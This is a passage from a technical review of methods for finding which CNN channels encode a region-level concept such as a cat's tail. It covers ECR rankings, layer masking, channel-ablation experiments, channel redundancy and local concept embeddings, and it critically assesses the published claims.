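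Comparing the energy inside the region with the energy outside it may seem to be another remedy, but it leaves the ranking unchanged. If the region covers a fraction $a$ of the image, the ratio of the average energy per pixel inside to that outside is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ECR}_i}{1-\mathrm{ECR}_i}\cdot\frac{1-a}{a}$$

This always rises with the ECR. The difference between the two averages does too, because every inversion has the same total energy. Subtracting the ECR of $B$ from every score doesn't change their order either, since it shifts them all by the same amount. To change the order, the user has to remove the shared pattern before squaring the pixel values.

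### Isolating the concept before it enters the network

Another approach is to keep the rest of the scene out of the network's input. Everything except the tail can be covered with a plain colour, but *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, explains that many fill colours aren't neutral to a network and can bias its response. Filling the hidden area by interpolation can reveal what was there, and generative models that fill it in may take a lot of computation to train.

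They instead use layer masking, a method by Balasubramanian and Feizi that passes the image and a mask through the network together. At each layer, it discards values that depend only on hidden pixels, so the network behaves as if the input had an irregular shape. Discarding every value near the mask's edge would make a small region shrink rapidly from layer to layer, so Balasubramanian and Feizi pad the edge with averages of neighbouring visible pixels. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that this padding can erase the shape of a closely outlined object, such as a car tyre.

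They solve this by giving the first convolutional layer the full image and applying the mask only afterwards. In ResNet-50, whose first filters cover 7 by 7 pixels, this lets in a narrow band of context around the outline. If a mask covers more than 25 per cent of the image, they shrink it by the size of the filter, because a mask of the background would otherwise reveal the outline of the object in front of it. For a narrow tail, the band of context, which contains the adjoining flank or carpet, could be a substantial part of what the network processes.

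*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) also uses layer masking but pads the edge at the first layer only. It feeds the network 100 image segments that show a concept and 100 that show other concepts. The difference between the two average responses, reduced to one number per channel, is the concept vector. Both sets of segments are masked the same way, so any artefact they share should partly cancel.

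They compared this construction with several others by using each to map the pixels that mattered most to ResNet-50's predictions on ImageNet. One test reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises, so a higher score is better. The other removes those pixels first, so a lower score is better. ConEx scored 59.2 and 8.3, compared with 57.0 and 10.6 for vectors built as in Visual-TCAV, an earlier method that uses full images. These results support isolating the concept, but the two constructions may differ in other ways, and the tests assess complete explanation maps rather than the order of the channels.

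With one outline, a user could run the network on the tail alone and on the rest of the photograph alone, then rank channels by the difference in average activation. The ECR would no longer help, because almost all the visible content would be inside the region. This removes the sofa and most of the cat from the input, but it can't replace averaging over 100 segments, so the ranking still wouldn't separate channels that respond to tails from those that respond to dark fur or this tail's particular shape. It may also miss channels that recognise a tail only when it is attached to a body.

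This scheme isolates the segment less well in vision transformers. Elisha and colleagues give the transformer the whole image and average the sixth-layer representations of the patches that overlap the segment. By that layer, the patches have already exchanged information with the rest of the image.

### Cancellation in the classifier

A classifier may remove much of the shared scene when it combines channels. Shu multiplies each inversion by the classifier's weight for a class and adds up the results:

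$$\sum_i w_i\tilde V_i = B\sum_i w_iC_i + \sum_i w_i\delta_i$$

Some weights are positive and others negative. If their contributions to the first sum balance, the shared scene cancels and only the weighted residuals remain. For ConvNeXt-Base on CUB, using the weights for the correct species, Shu summed the positively weighted and negatively weighted channels separately and found that 0.425 of the energy lay on the bird in each case. Summing all the channels together raised this fraction to 0.722. The ratio of energy outside the bird to energy on it fell from 1.35 to 0.39.

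Shu puts the typical foreground area at 40 to 55 per cent of the image, so each part alone has about as much of its energy on the foreground as it would if the energy were spread evenly. The energy concentrates on the foreground only when the two parts are combined, as expected from cancellation. A more direct test would compare the size of $\sum_i w_iC_i$ with the sum of its terms' absolute values.

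For a tail ranking, this is a reason to look at the residuals, since they may contain most of what distinguishes one class from another. The cancellation doesn't correct the ECR of any single channel, because it happens only in the sum. A scene that cancels in the picture also may not cancel in the class score, because the correctors rescale each channel's signal before the weights are applied to the inversions.

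Shu found no such gain in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on Pets. Combining the positive and negative parts didn't concentrate the energy on the animal more than both parts did separately. The transformer may combine its features differently, or the inversion method may work less well there, since Shu had to move the correctors to the boundaries between transformer blocks.

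## Testing a ranking by removing channels: the Birman cat's tail

Ablation can test a ranking by setting channels to zero in the ranked order and measuring how the network's output changes. Shu did this with the ECR ranking for the Birman's tail, computed from the complete inversions without subtracting the shared scene.

### Three orders of removal

Shu took one Birman photograph from the test set, outlined the tail by hand, ranked all the channels of the network's final stage by ECR, and kept this ranking fixed. For every Birman photograph in the test set, Shu set a growing fraction of these channels to zero, reran the classifier on the rest, and recorded the probability of "Birman". The descending order removes the channels with the highest ECR first, and the ascending order starts with the lowest. The random figures are averages over 50 random orders.

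| Channels removed | Descending | Random | Ascending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

These are approximate means over the Birman test photographs. In the first version of the preprint, Shu reports that the ascending curve stays almost level with the intact network until about 60 per cent of the channels are removed, so the intact network's mean must be close to 0.94. Removing the top-ranked 40 per cent therefore lowers the mean by about 0.10, and removing the top-ranked 70 per cent lowers it by about 0.33.

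Shu doesn't name the network used in this experiment. ConvNeXt-Base is a reasonable guess because the neighbouring experiments use it, and 40 per cent of its channels would be 410 and 70 per cent would be 717. The photographs presumably come from the 37-breed Pets collection, since none of Shu's other datasets has a Birman class.

The results support the modest claim that a ranking from one outlined photograph carries over to other photographs of the same breed and predicts which channels the "Birman" output depends on. Nobody outlined the tails in the other photographs, yet the order of removal makes a difference of 0.27 at 70 per cent.

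Whether a random order could do as much damage depends on the spread of the random results as well as their average. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) shows how wide that spread can be. Removing 140 channels that were sensitive to a visual illusion reduced a measure of the illusion inside the network by 43.8 per cent. Across 500 random sets of 140 channels, the average reduction was 4.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from −21.4 to 28.2 per cent. Averaging the Birman results over many photographs removes some of the noise, but not the differences between random orders, because each order applies to all the photographs.

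### Why the curves bend late and meet at the end

If the classifier is linear, as in Shu's other experiments on this collection, zeroing a channel removes exactly one term from each breed's score. Let $y$ be "Birman", $c$ a rival breed and $S$ the set of removed channels. The lead of "Birman" over $c$, and the resulting probability, are

$$m_c = b_y - b_c + \sum_{i\notin S}\left(w_i^{(y)}-w_i^{(c)}\right)\bar h_i, \qquad P(y)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq y}e^{-m_c}}$$

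When all the channels are removed, only the constants $b$ remain. These are the same for every photograph and every order, so the three curves must meet at 100 per cent removal. In the first version, Shu says that they converge to chance, which would be 1/37, or about 0.03, but this is true only if the constants are equal.

The formula also explains why random removal lowers the probability so little at first. If we ignore the constants, removing a random 70 per cent of the channels reduces each lead to 30 per cent of its original size on average. With a single rival and a lead of 10, the probability starts at 0.99995. It is still 0.95 when the lead falls to 3, and 0.73 when the lead falls to 1, as it would after removing 90 per cent of the channels. Because the probability can stay high after most of the evidence has gone, the flat start of the ascending curve doesn't show that the low-ECR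 channels contributed nothing.

The ascending curve is still at 0.88 with 70 per cent of the channels removed, so it has to fall steeply over the last 30 per cent. But Shu reports that it also falls below the random curve once more than 80 per cent are removed. This needs explaining, because the channels that remain have the highest ECR, yet they support "Birman" less well than the same number of randomly chosen channels.

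Shu's explanation is that the remaining channels are too similar to cancel the shared scene. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it separately, and the crossing is a problem for the ranking whatever the cause. The top fifth and the other four fifths together make up the whole lead over each rival, so if the top fifth contributes less than its share, removing it first should do *less* damage than removing a random fifth. This reasoning is only approximate with 36 rivals, because a set of channels can help against one breed and hurt against another, but it suggests that the separation in the table comes largely from channels in the middle of the ranking. Someone looking for tail channels would start at the top. The figures for 70 per cent removal do show that the top 30 per cent perform better than a random 30 per cent.

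Plotting the first few per cent of the descending curve on its own scale would settle this. Shu claims in the first version that this curve falls faster than the random one at every removal rate, but limits the claim to the middle and high rates in the revised version.

### Redundancy among the channels

Shu's pruning experiments show that channels also overlap in what they encode. Each experiment trains a new classifier on the channels that are kept. With ConvNeXt-Base on CIFAR-100, discarding a random 90 per cent of the channels lowered accuracy from 88.23 to 87.51 per cent. Keeping the channels with the most activation energy instead gave 87.44 per cent, and selecting them for variety gave 87.50 per cent.

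On the pet photographs, the other three networks all lose much more accuracy than ConvNeXt-Base. On CIFAR-100, only ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 lose more. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after discarding a random 90 per cent of the channels.

| Network | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 88.23 → 87.51 | 94.39 → 93.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.23 → 78.61 | 90.76 → 85.39 |
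| ResNet-18 | 78.09 → 75.11 | 89.32 → 78.64 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.60 → 80.02 | 88.58 → 74.68 |

The missing name of the network in the Birman experiment therefore matters. With only a tenth of its channels, ConvNeXt-Base recognises the breeds almost as well as before, while DenseNet-121 loses 14 points.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) independently found the same kind of redundancy in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They trained linear classifiers on random subsets of the final-layer features to find the largest fraction they could discard while keeping 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy. For ResNet-50, they could discard 90 per cent of the features on the pet photographs, which agrees well with Shu's figures. On CIFAR-100 they could discard only 50 per cent, whereas Shu's ResNet-50 loses almost no accuracy with 90 per cent removed. One possible reason is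 that Shu's network had further training on CIFAR-100, which Shu labels "in-distribution".

Nanda and colleagues' explanation is that, above a certain size, a random subset of $k$ features does about as well as the $k$ directions along which the whole layer varies most. A layer with many more channels than important directions can therefore do without most of its channels. Shu estimates that ConvNeXt-Base's 1,024 channels vary along about 123 effective directions, and keeping a tenth of the channels leaves 103. This redundancy can exist without every channel containing the whole scene, so it is weak evidence for Shu's account of the inversions.

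A small average loss in accuracy on the pet photographs can also hide a larger loss for Birmans. Nanda and colleagues warn that relying on a subset of the features can increase the differences in accuracy between classes.

In the Birman experiment, the weights stay fixed, so the drop in accuracy for Birmans measures how much this classifier relies on the removed channels. The pruning experiments train a new classifier, which can find the same information in other channels. Removing the top-ranked channels and then retraining would show whether the remaining ones could replace them. If accuracy for Birmans recovered fully, the top-ranked channels would be ones the original classifier uses, but not the only ones with the information.

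A few channels can matter a great deal to one class even when a network has redundancy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing the five most informative units for a class from a scene-recognition network lowered accuracy for that class by about 28 per cent, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent. Removing random sets of units had a negligible effect. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removing four of 512 units lowered a scene classifier's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Removing 20 lowered it to 53.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Neither network was retrained after the units were removed.

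Both studies chose units by the damage that removing them caused, while the ECR ranking comes from a region of a picture, so removing its top channels should do less damage. The studies also measured accuracy rather than probability, so a direct comparison is rough. Ranking channels the same way, by their measured effect on "Birman", would provide a useful benchmark. It would show how much damage removing a small set can do, and therefore how much of that damage the tail ranking achieves.

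### Explanations other than the tail

The experiment measures the probability of a breed, and a drop in that probability is consistent with several explanations of what the removed channels do.

The channels ranked highest for the tail might respond to the animal in general. A channel whose inversion emphasises the whole cat will tend to have a high ECR for the tail, as it would for the head or the flank. Such channels should matter for recognising the breed. The control is to draw regions of the same size on the head, the body and the background, rank the channels again for each region, and repeat the removal. If the head ranking does as much damage as the tail ranking, the ECR may only be separating cat channels from the rest. If the ranking for a patch of carpet does as much damage, the ECR isn't making even that distinction. This control takes little extra computation, because the channel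 inversions of the reference image already exist and only the mask changes. Sliding the tail-shaped mask over the whole photograph would give a range of results for arbitrary regions, a more demanding comparison than removing channels in random orders.

Alternatively, the high-ECR channels may simply be more active on Birman photographs. Zeroing a channel that is already close to zero has almost no effect. If the channels at the bottom of the ranking are mostly inactive, the ascending curve will stay flat and the descending curve will fall faster than the random one, even if the ranking has nothing to do with the tail. Removing channels in order of activation energy would test this. A closer test would match each high-ECR channel with a low-ECR channel of similar energy and compare the damage from removing each set.

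*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of channels with exceptionally large values, explains why channels should be matched by magnitude. Comparing a channel with a randomly chosen one doesn't separate the effect of its identity from the effect of its size. The paper therefore estimates how the property of interest varies with magnitude among ordinary channels, then tests whether the channel in question exceeds the value its magnitude predicts. This works only if channels of comparable magnitude exist. With a thousand or so channels, there should be enough for most of the tail ranking, though perhaps not for the strongest channels.

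The high-ECR channels might also have large classifier weights for "Birman". Ordering channels by that weight is the obvious control, and ordering them by the weight multiplied by the mean activation is a stronger one. But matching channels on this product for every rival breed would make the test uninformative, because the products completely determine a linear classifier's result. Removing either of two perfectly matched sets would do equal damage, even if one consisted entirely of tail detectors. The product is useful as a benchmark for the largest possible effect, but the user still needs the comparison between regions to find out why the ECR predicts the effect of removing channels.

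The probabilities of other breeds would show whether the damage is specific to Birmans. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) include this control in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They estimate how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributes to the network's top class score, then group channels that tend to contribute together. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they remove the leading channels of the group most closely associated with that class, then compare accuracy on it with accuracy on a randomly chosen other class. Removing 2 per cent of the channels, taken from the two groups most closely associated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

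Melander and colleagues also run the reverse test, keeping only the selected channels, and the resulting networks could accurately classify only the target class. The far end of the ascending curve is a version of this test for the tail ranking, and there the ranking performs worse than random selection. They also repeat both tests with groups of channels derived from activations. With these groups, more channels had to be removed to eliminate the target class, so the comparison separates the value of their selection method from the effect of removing any set of class-related channels.

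A further test of the tail ranking could remove channels in the same fixed order on photographs of the other 36 breeds and record the probability of the correct breed each time. A similar drop for every breed would suggest that the channels are generally useful. A drop only for Birmans would rule that out, but the channels might still respond to the breed's face or coat. Recording which breeds become more probable as the Birman probability falls would also help.

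None of these controls measures a response to tails directly. A further test could sort the Birman test photographs by whether the tail is visible, which takes one yes-or-no label per picture. If the top-ranked channels respond to the tail, removing them should hurt classification more in the photographs where it is visible. Pose and framing also differ between the two groups, so the comparison should include the head ranking, whose effect shouldn't vary with the tail's visibility in the same way.

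The ranking might depend on details of the single reference photograph. Repeating the whole procedure with several reference photographs would show how much the rankings and curves vary. The reference photograph is also one of the test photographs, and leaving it out would be cleaner. This matters less, because with about 100 test photographs per breed, one photograph can change a mean probability by at most about 0.01.

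### What the revised version no longer claims

In the first version, Shu calls the experiment the first demonstration of causal concept localization at the channel level from a single annotation, and says that no method in the Grad-CAM family, which produces heatmaps of the pixels that matter to a class, can do the same. The revised version drops both claims, as well as the statement that the low-ECR channels are "genuinely tail-irrelevant", which a breed probability can't establish.

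The revised version also drops the argument that the curves could not have separated if the channels had no spatial specialisation. They could have separated if, for example, ECR happened to correlate with activation strength. The first version also describes a gap of more than 0.3 between the descending and ascending orders "across a wide ablation range", but its own figures give gaps of 0.10 at 40 per cent and 0.27 at 70 per cent. The revised version gives 0.3 only as a lower bound on the largest gap.

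Shu makes a similar change to the pruning results. In the first version, Shu uses results from ConvNeXt-Base alone to refute the idea that channels specialise in parts of the image. In the revised version, Shu adds the other three networks and describes the results as evidence of broad redundancy.

The revised conclusion about the tail experiment is that the channels associated with the tail region contribute substantially to Birman predictions. The data support this for large sets of channels. Shu still presents the result as evidence of "concept selectivity", but that claim would need at least the comparison with other regions of the cat.

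## Fitting channel weights to one mask: local concept embeddings

The activation scores and the ECR rate each channel separately. Another approach fits the weights of all the channels together so that their weighted sum reproduces the mask. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec does this with many labelled images per concept. Mikriukov and colleagues use only one image and call the resulting concept vector a local concept embedding (LoCE). They first posted their method in 2023, and the *International Journal of Computer Vision* later accepted it.

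### From channels to a mask

Let $h_k$ be the map of channel $k$ and $v_k$ its weight. The method adds up the weighted maps and rescales the sum to 100 by 100 pixels:

$$P = p\Big(\sum_k v_k h_k\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the rescaling. The mask is resized to match, giving each pixel $j$ a value $c_j$ of 1 or 0. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each value of $P$ into a number between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if this number is above ½, which happens exactly where the weighted sum is positive.

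If a fraction $a$ of the $n$ pixels lies inside the region, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \Big[(1-a)\,c_j\,\sigma(P_j) + a\,(1-c_j)\,(1-\sigma(P_j))\Big]$$

The factors $1-a$ and $a$ give a small region the same total influence as a large background. Mikriukov and colleagues print this formula without the leading minus sign, but they take the loss from Fong and Vedaldi, whose version has it. Without the sign, minimising would produce the inverse of the mask. Collecting terms gives a simpler form:

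$$L(v) = -a(1-a)\,\big[1 + m_{\text{in}} - m_{\text{out}}\big]$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ are the averages of $\sigma(P)$ inside and outside the region. The fit therefore looks for the weights that make the gap between these two averages as large as possible.

All the weights start at zero, so $\sigma(P)$ is ½ everywhere. At that point, the slope of the loss for channel $k$ is

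$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_k} = -\frac{a(1-a)}{4}\,\big(\mu_k^{\text{in}}-\mu_k^{\text{out}}\big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference of means from the activation rankings, here taken over the rescaled map. The first step therefore uses the same information as ranking the channels separately, and only later steps account for what the other channels already contribute. Mikriukov and colleagues use AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first update moves every weight by about 0.1, upwards for channels that are more active inside the region and downwards for those less active there. They run 50 passes over the data, which means 50 updates for one image.

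Suppose the tail fills three of 49 cells and the rest of the cat fills twelve. A "cat" channel has an activation of 2 on the whole cat and 0 elsewhere. A "torso" channel has an activation of 3 on the rest of the cat and 1 everywhere else, including the tail. The table shows the weighted sum in each area and the overlap with the tail, counting each cell as one pixel.

| Cat weight | Torso weight | Tail | Rest of cat | Elsewhere | IoU |
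| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting the torso channel from the cat channel outlines the tail, which neither channel does alone. The first update already produces this combination, with weights of 0.1 for the cat channel and −0.1 for the torso channel, because their differences of means are about 1.5 and −0.5. Larger weights leave the mask unchanged and widen the gap between $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$, from 0.05 after the first update to 0.91 at weights of 3 and −3.

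### What a large weight means

The torso channel responds less to the tail than to the rest of the cat, but it gets as large a weight as the cat channel because it rules out the torso. In general, the weights separate the concept from everything else in this particular image, so even a channel for the sofa can get a large weight.

The largest weight in absolute value can even belong to a channel with no spatial information. In the earlier comparison of activation scores, channel C had 10 on the tail and 7 elsewhere, and channel A had 4 everywhere. Weights of 1 for C and −2 for A give a sum of 2 on the tail and −1 elsewhere, which is a perfect mask. Channel A needs the larger weight because the formula has no constant term, so A has to bring the background below zero.

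Ranking channels by the product of weight and difference of means is therefore more informative than ranking them by the size of the weight, because these products add up to the gap between the mean weighted sum inside the region and the mean outside it. By this measure, channel C scores 3 and channel A scores 0. The cat and torso channels, with weights of 1 and −1, score about 1.5 and 0.5. The sign of the weight distinguishes their roles, being positive for the cat channel, which supports the tail, and negative for the torso channel, which helps exclude the background.

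### Background bias as a limit and as a finding

The vector depends on the background. Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of a cat on a sofa, whose vector might amount to "fluffy minus sofa". If a dog is beside the cat, "fluffy" no longer separates the cat from its surroundings, and the vector might become "fluffy minus dog". They don't expect a vector from one image to work well on another, and recommend averaging groups of vectors before applying them to new images.

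The background also affected searches for similar vectors. A search starting from a cat beside a monitor mostly returned other cats with monitors or laptops in the background, and one starting from a person with a surfboard returned other surfing scenes. A search starting from people playing baseball also returned skiers, so the network seems to group these pictures by sporting activity more than by setting. The vectors furthest from the rest of their concept came from unusual contexts, from close-ups such as a single hand labelled "person", and from faulty masks, including a capybara with only its contour filled in. These judgements come from looking at examples, but they show how background bias can help a user find a problem in the data or the network.

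The bias is still present with a single outline, but only a second picture would reveal it. For example, the weights for the Birman's tail may count sofa features as evidence against the tail. Mikriukov and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a variant that needs no further outlines. It pastes the outlined object onto many random backgrounds, at different positions, and fits one vector to all the resulting images. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) uses randomised backgrounds to find the source of the bias. If a vector improves when its training images have random backgrounds, the original bias came from the concept's training data and can be removed. Problems that remain may indicate a bias in the network itself.

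### How well fitted weights reproduce a mask

Mikriukov and colleagues tested three convolutional networks (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and the object detector YOLOv5) and three that use transformers (ViT, Swin and the object detector DETR). The main dataset was a subset of MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The subset had 3,212 masks for 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals. They also used PASCAL VOC, a simpler collection with 2,147 masks, and 165 photographs of capybaras, which the networks hadn't seen in training.

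Across the tested layers, the average IoU between a fitted mask and the true one ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 on COCO, 0.61 to 0.81 on PASCAL VOC and 0.75 to 0.91 on the capybaras. These ranges exclude Swin, whose early layers mostly failed. Scores were highest for the capybara, an unfamiliar animal, probably because it usually appears large and in a simple scene. A tail is more like the small objects in COCO's cluttered scenes.

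The next table compares methods on COCO, using the last layer tested in each network. "Single channel" is Network Dissection's approach of representing each concept by one channel. "Top 16" is Net2Vec with only 16 nonzero weights. One of the two averages combines LoCEs over the whole dataset, and the other combines only those in the best-matching cluster of similar vectors.

| Network | Single channel | Net2Vec, top 16 | Net2Vec | Average of all LoCEs | Best cluster average | LoCE on its own image |
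| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Swin | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The last column scores each LoCE on the image and mask it was fitted to, so it isn't a test result. Mikriukov and colleagues use it as a reference for the best that the averages could achieve. Even with this advantage, LoCE scored at most 0.01 higher than a Net2Vec vector fitted to the whole dataset in three of the six networks. The gap is much larger in the shallowest layers they compared, such as 0.65 against 0.40 in EfficientNet. They suggest that LoCE may be using simple features there that happen to separate this object from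 this background. If so, the higher score partly reflects background bias.

The LoCE paper doesn't measure how well a single LoCE works on other images, which a user with one outline would need to know. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025) reports that a vector made from one image fails to highlight the concept on a new one. However, its vectors are weighted sums of the activations where the concept appears and aren't fitted to separate the concept from the background, so the finding doesn't directly apply to LoCE.

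### One channel, a few channels or all of them

The scores of about 0.2 for single channels may be too low. Mikriukov and colleagues used the same cut-off for every method, so a single channel counts as active wherever its value is positive. Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations, which gives much tighter masks.

Fong and Vedaldi made a fairer comparison by applying this threshold to every channel before fitting the weights. They also chose the best single channel on training images and scored it on different images. The fitted combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6 per cent of the concepts in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 75.7 per cent in its fifth. In networks trained with labels, combinations scored on average two to four times higher than the best single channels.

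Fong and Vedaldi found that when a combination of channels did worse than a single channel, the concept usually either had only 10 to 100 training images, which led to overfitting, or covered less than 1 per cent of the picture. One outlined tail is far less data than even 10 images. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is simple enough not to overfit even on one image, but Net2Vec is also linear, so its failures are hard to reconcile with this argument.

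The evidence on how many channels a concept needs is mixed. Fong and Vedaldi fitted all the weights, kept the channels with the largest weights and refitted those weights. Accuracy peaked at eight of 256 channels for object parts, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. But Mikriukov and colleagues found that restricting Net2Vec to 16 channels lowered IoU by 0.16 to 0.31. They describe the restriction as setting the other weights to zero and don't mention a second fit. That could explain much of the loss, since the remaining weights were fitted jointly with the ones removed. In the cat and torso example, deleting the torso channel lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.20.

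A few channels may therefore be enough for a tail, if the user refits their weights after choosing them. Nothing in LoCE's loss discourages small weights on hundreds of channels, so it doesn't push the fit towards a short list. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights would, but it makes the choice among similar channels less reliable.

Joint fitting and separate ranking also differ most when channels are similar. Suppose the network has ten identical copies of a tail channel. A separate ranking puts all ten at the top. A joint fit starting from zero gives each copy the same weight, a tenth of what a single copy would need, so all ten may rank below an unrelated channel that corrects a few pixels at the edge. The penalty on absolute weights is the same however the total is divided among the copies, so with that penalty the fit may keep one copy and drop the other nine. Joint fitting is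 better for finding a combination of channels that outlines the tail, but it can miss individual channels that respond to the tail, so separate ranking is better for finding them all.

With many images, ranking channels by their own IoU and ranking them by their fitted weights give somewhat similar results. Fong and Vedaldi compared each channel's IoU with its fitted weight, counting negative weights as zero. The correlation was statistically significant for 82 per cent of concepts in AlexNet's fifth layer and 47 per cent in its first. But with 256 channels, a correlation of about 0.16 is enough to be significant at the level they used, so the two rankings could still put different channels first.

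### More weights than cells

For a layer like the last one in ConvNeXt-Base, the fit has 1,024 weights but only 49 cells to constrain them, even after the map is enlarged. The weights can therefore change in at least 975 independent ways without changing the weighted sum in any cell of the reference image. All the resulting weight vectors fit the tail equally well in this photograph, but they can give different masks on other photographs.

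For the same reason, a good fit is weak evidence that the network represents tails. If the activations in the 49 cells are linearly independent, some set of weights will reproduce any pattern of cells, including three arbitrary cells of carpet. Actual fits are imperfect partly because a coarse map can't follow the true outline and partly because the optimisation can stall. Unlike the usual cross-entropy loss, this loss has no logarithm, so a pixel with a confidently wrong value barely affects the slope. Mikriukov and colleagues note that the loss is not convex, which means the optimisation can get stuck in a poor local solution. They kept it to stay comparable with Net2Vec and suggest cross-entropy as an alternative.

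Their ablations show that whether a fit succeeds depends heavily on the starting weights. On 950 COCO images, they compared weights that started at zero, at one, and at random values from two distributions, and counted a fit as failed if its IoU was zero. In one layer of DETR, 96.6 per cent of fits failed when starting from ones, compared with 1.2 per cent from zeros. Starting from zeros generally failed least, but in Swin's first tested layer it failed on 96.7 per cent of images.

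Resolution matters because a small mask can vanish when it is shrunk. In EfficientNet's shallowest tested layer, failures fell from 14.5 per cent at 50 by 50 pixels to 4.5 per cent at 100 by 100 and 0.4 per cent at 200 by 200. Mikriukov and colleagues chose 100 by 100 because 200 by 200 takes four times as much computation, but the extra computation is easily manageable for a user with one image.

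These ablations measure mask quality. To test the weights' stability, Mikriukov and colleagues added random noise to the images and correlated the new weights with the old. In EfficientNet's last tested layer, the correlation was 0.95 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1 per cent of the maximum pixel value, and 0.62 at 10 per cent. Across all the networks and layers, the average correlation at 10 per cent noise was between 0.47 and 0.85. They describe this as robust, but it is less reassuring for a channel ranking. A correlation of 0.62 leaves room for many changes near the top of the list, and a noisy copy of a cat photograph differs much less from the original than a photograph of another cat does.

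The simplest way to make the weights better determined is to add a penalty on the sum of their squares, which favors small weights among those that match the mask about equally well. With a convex loss, the solution is then unique and doesn't depend on the starting point, though it may still be wrong.

Photographs without a tail would add information, and they need no outlines because their masks are zero everywhere. Twenty of them would bring the number of cells to 1,029, slightly more than the number of channels, although neighbouring cells are too similar to count as independent. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses equal numbers of images with and without the concept when it fits vectors to masks. In the LoCE loss, the user would have to compute the balance $a$ over all the images together, because an image with an empty mask has $a=0$ and would otherwise contribute nothing. The extra photographs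 would help rule out channels that respond to sofas and carpets, but the fit would still have only one example of a tail.

### How much the vectors vary within a concept

To find out how reliable a single example is, Mikriukov and colleagues fitted a vector to every mask in the dataset and examined how the vectors clustered. In both object detectors, the vectors for cars formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, they formed only near and middle-distance groups, perhaps because those networks were trained on pictures dominated by one object. Vectors for people grouped by activity, such as tennis or skiing. The researchers chose by hand where to divide the clusters, so the number of groups depends on their choice, but the contents of the groups show that distance and setting influence the weights.

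Vectors for different concepts also mix. Mikriukov and colleagues clustered all the COCO vectors together and measured purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. In the last tested layer, purity ranged from 0.22 for DETR to 0.61 for Swin. In EfficientNet it was 0.47, so more than half of the vectors were in a cluster where another concept was more common. They also report that over 20 per cent of a vector's immediate neighbours came from a different concept.

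The vectors for cats and dogs overlapped in every network, as did those for cars, trucks and buses. In EfficientNet, the smallest distance between a cat vector and a vector for another concept was only 7 per cent of the average distance between two cat vectors. For zebras, the same ratio was 78 per cent. A single labelling error can make this smallest distance misleading, and Mikriukov and colleagues did find identical regions labelled as both car and truck, but one bad pair can't explain the low purity.

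One outline of the Birman's tail therefore gives one sample from a distribution that is wide and may be divided into clusters. Averaging over several outlines doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average of all LoCEs scored below Net2Vec in every network in the table, by 0.06 in EfficientNet and by 0.34 in Swin. Averages within clusters did much better, although choosing the best-matching cluster for each image gives them an advantage. *Concept Activation Regions*, an earlier method, addresses the same problem by representing a concept as a region that can contain several clusters instead of as a single direction.

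Some of the variation may come from the fitting itself. With more weights than cells, two photographs could give distant vectors even if the network responded to both tails the same way. The searches that returned similar scenes suggest the distances aren't all noise. But Mikriukov and colleagues tested only trained networks, so they couldn't measure how much structure arises without learned concepts.

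Paulke, Hansen and colleagues, in *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), applied LoCE to five concepts in street scenes (road, building, vegetation, car and person) and included an untrained network as a control. The silhouette score, which is 1 for compact, well-separated groups and around 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.43 for the untrained network and 0.53, 0.54 and 0.73 for three networks trained without labels. Training clearly improved the separation, but the untrained network already reached more than half of the best score. One possible reason is that roads, buildings and cars differ in brightness, texture and position, which even random filters can pick up.

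Paulke and colleagues also found no distinct sub-concepts in any of their networks. They used different architectures and smaller images, so this doesn't refute the earlier clusters of near and distant cars. The result suggests that how a concept divides depends on the network and the dataset, so a user can't assume that tails will split into the same groups in different networks.

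## Ranking channels by their relevance to the output within the region

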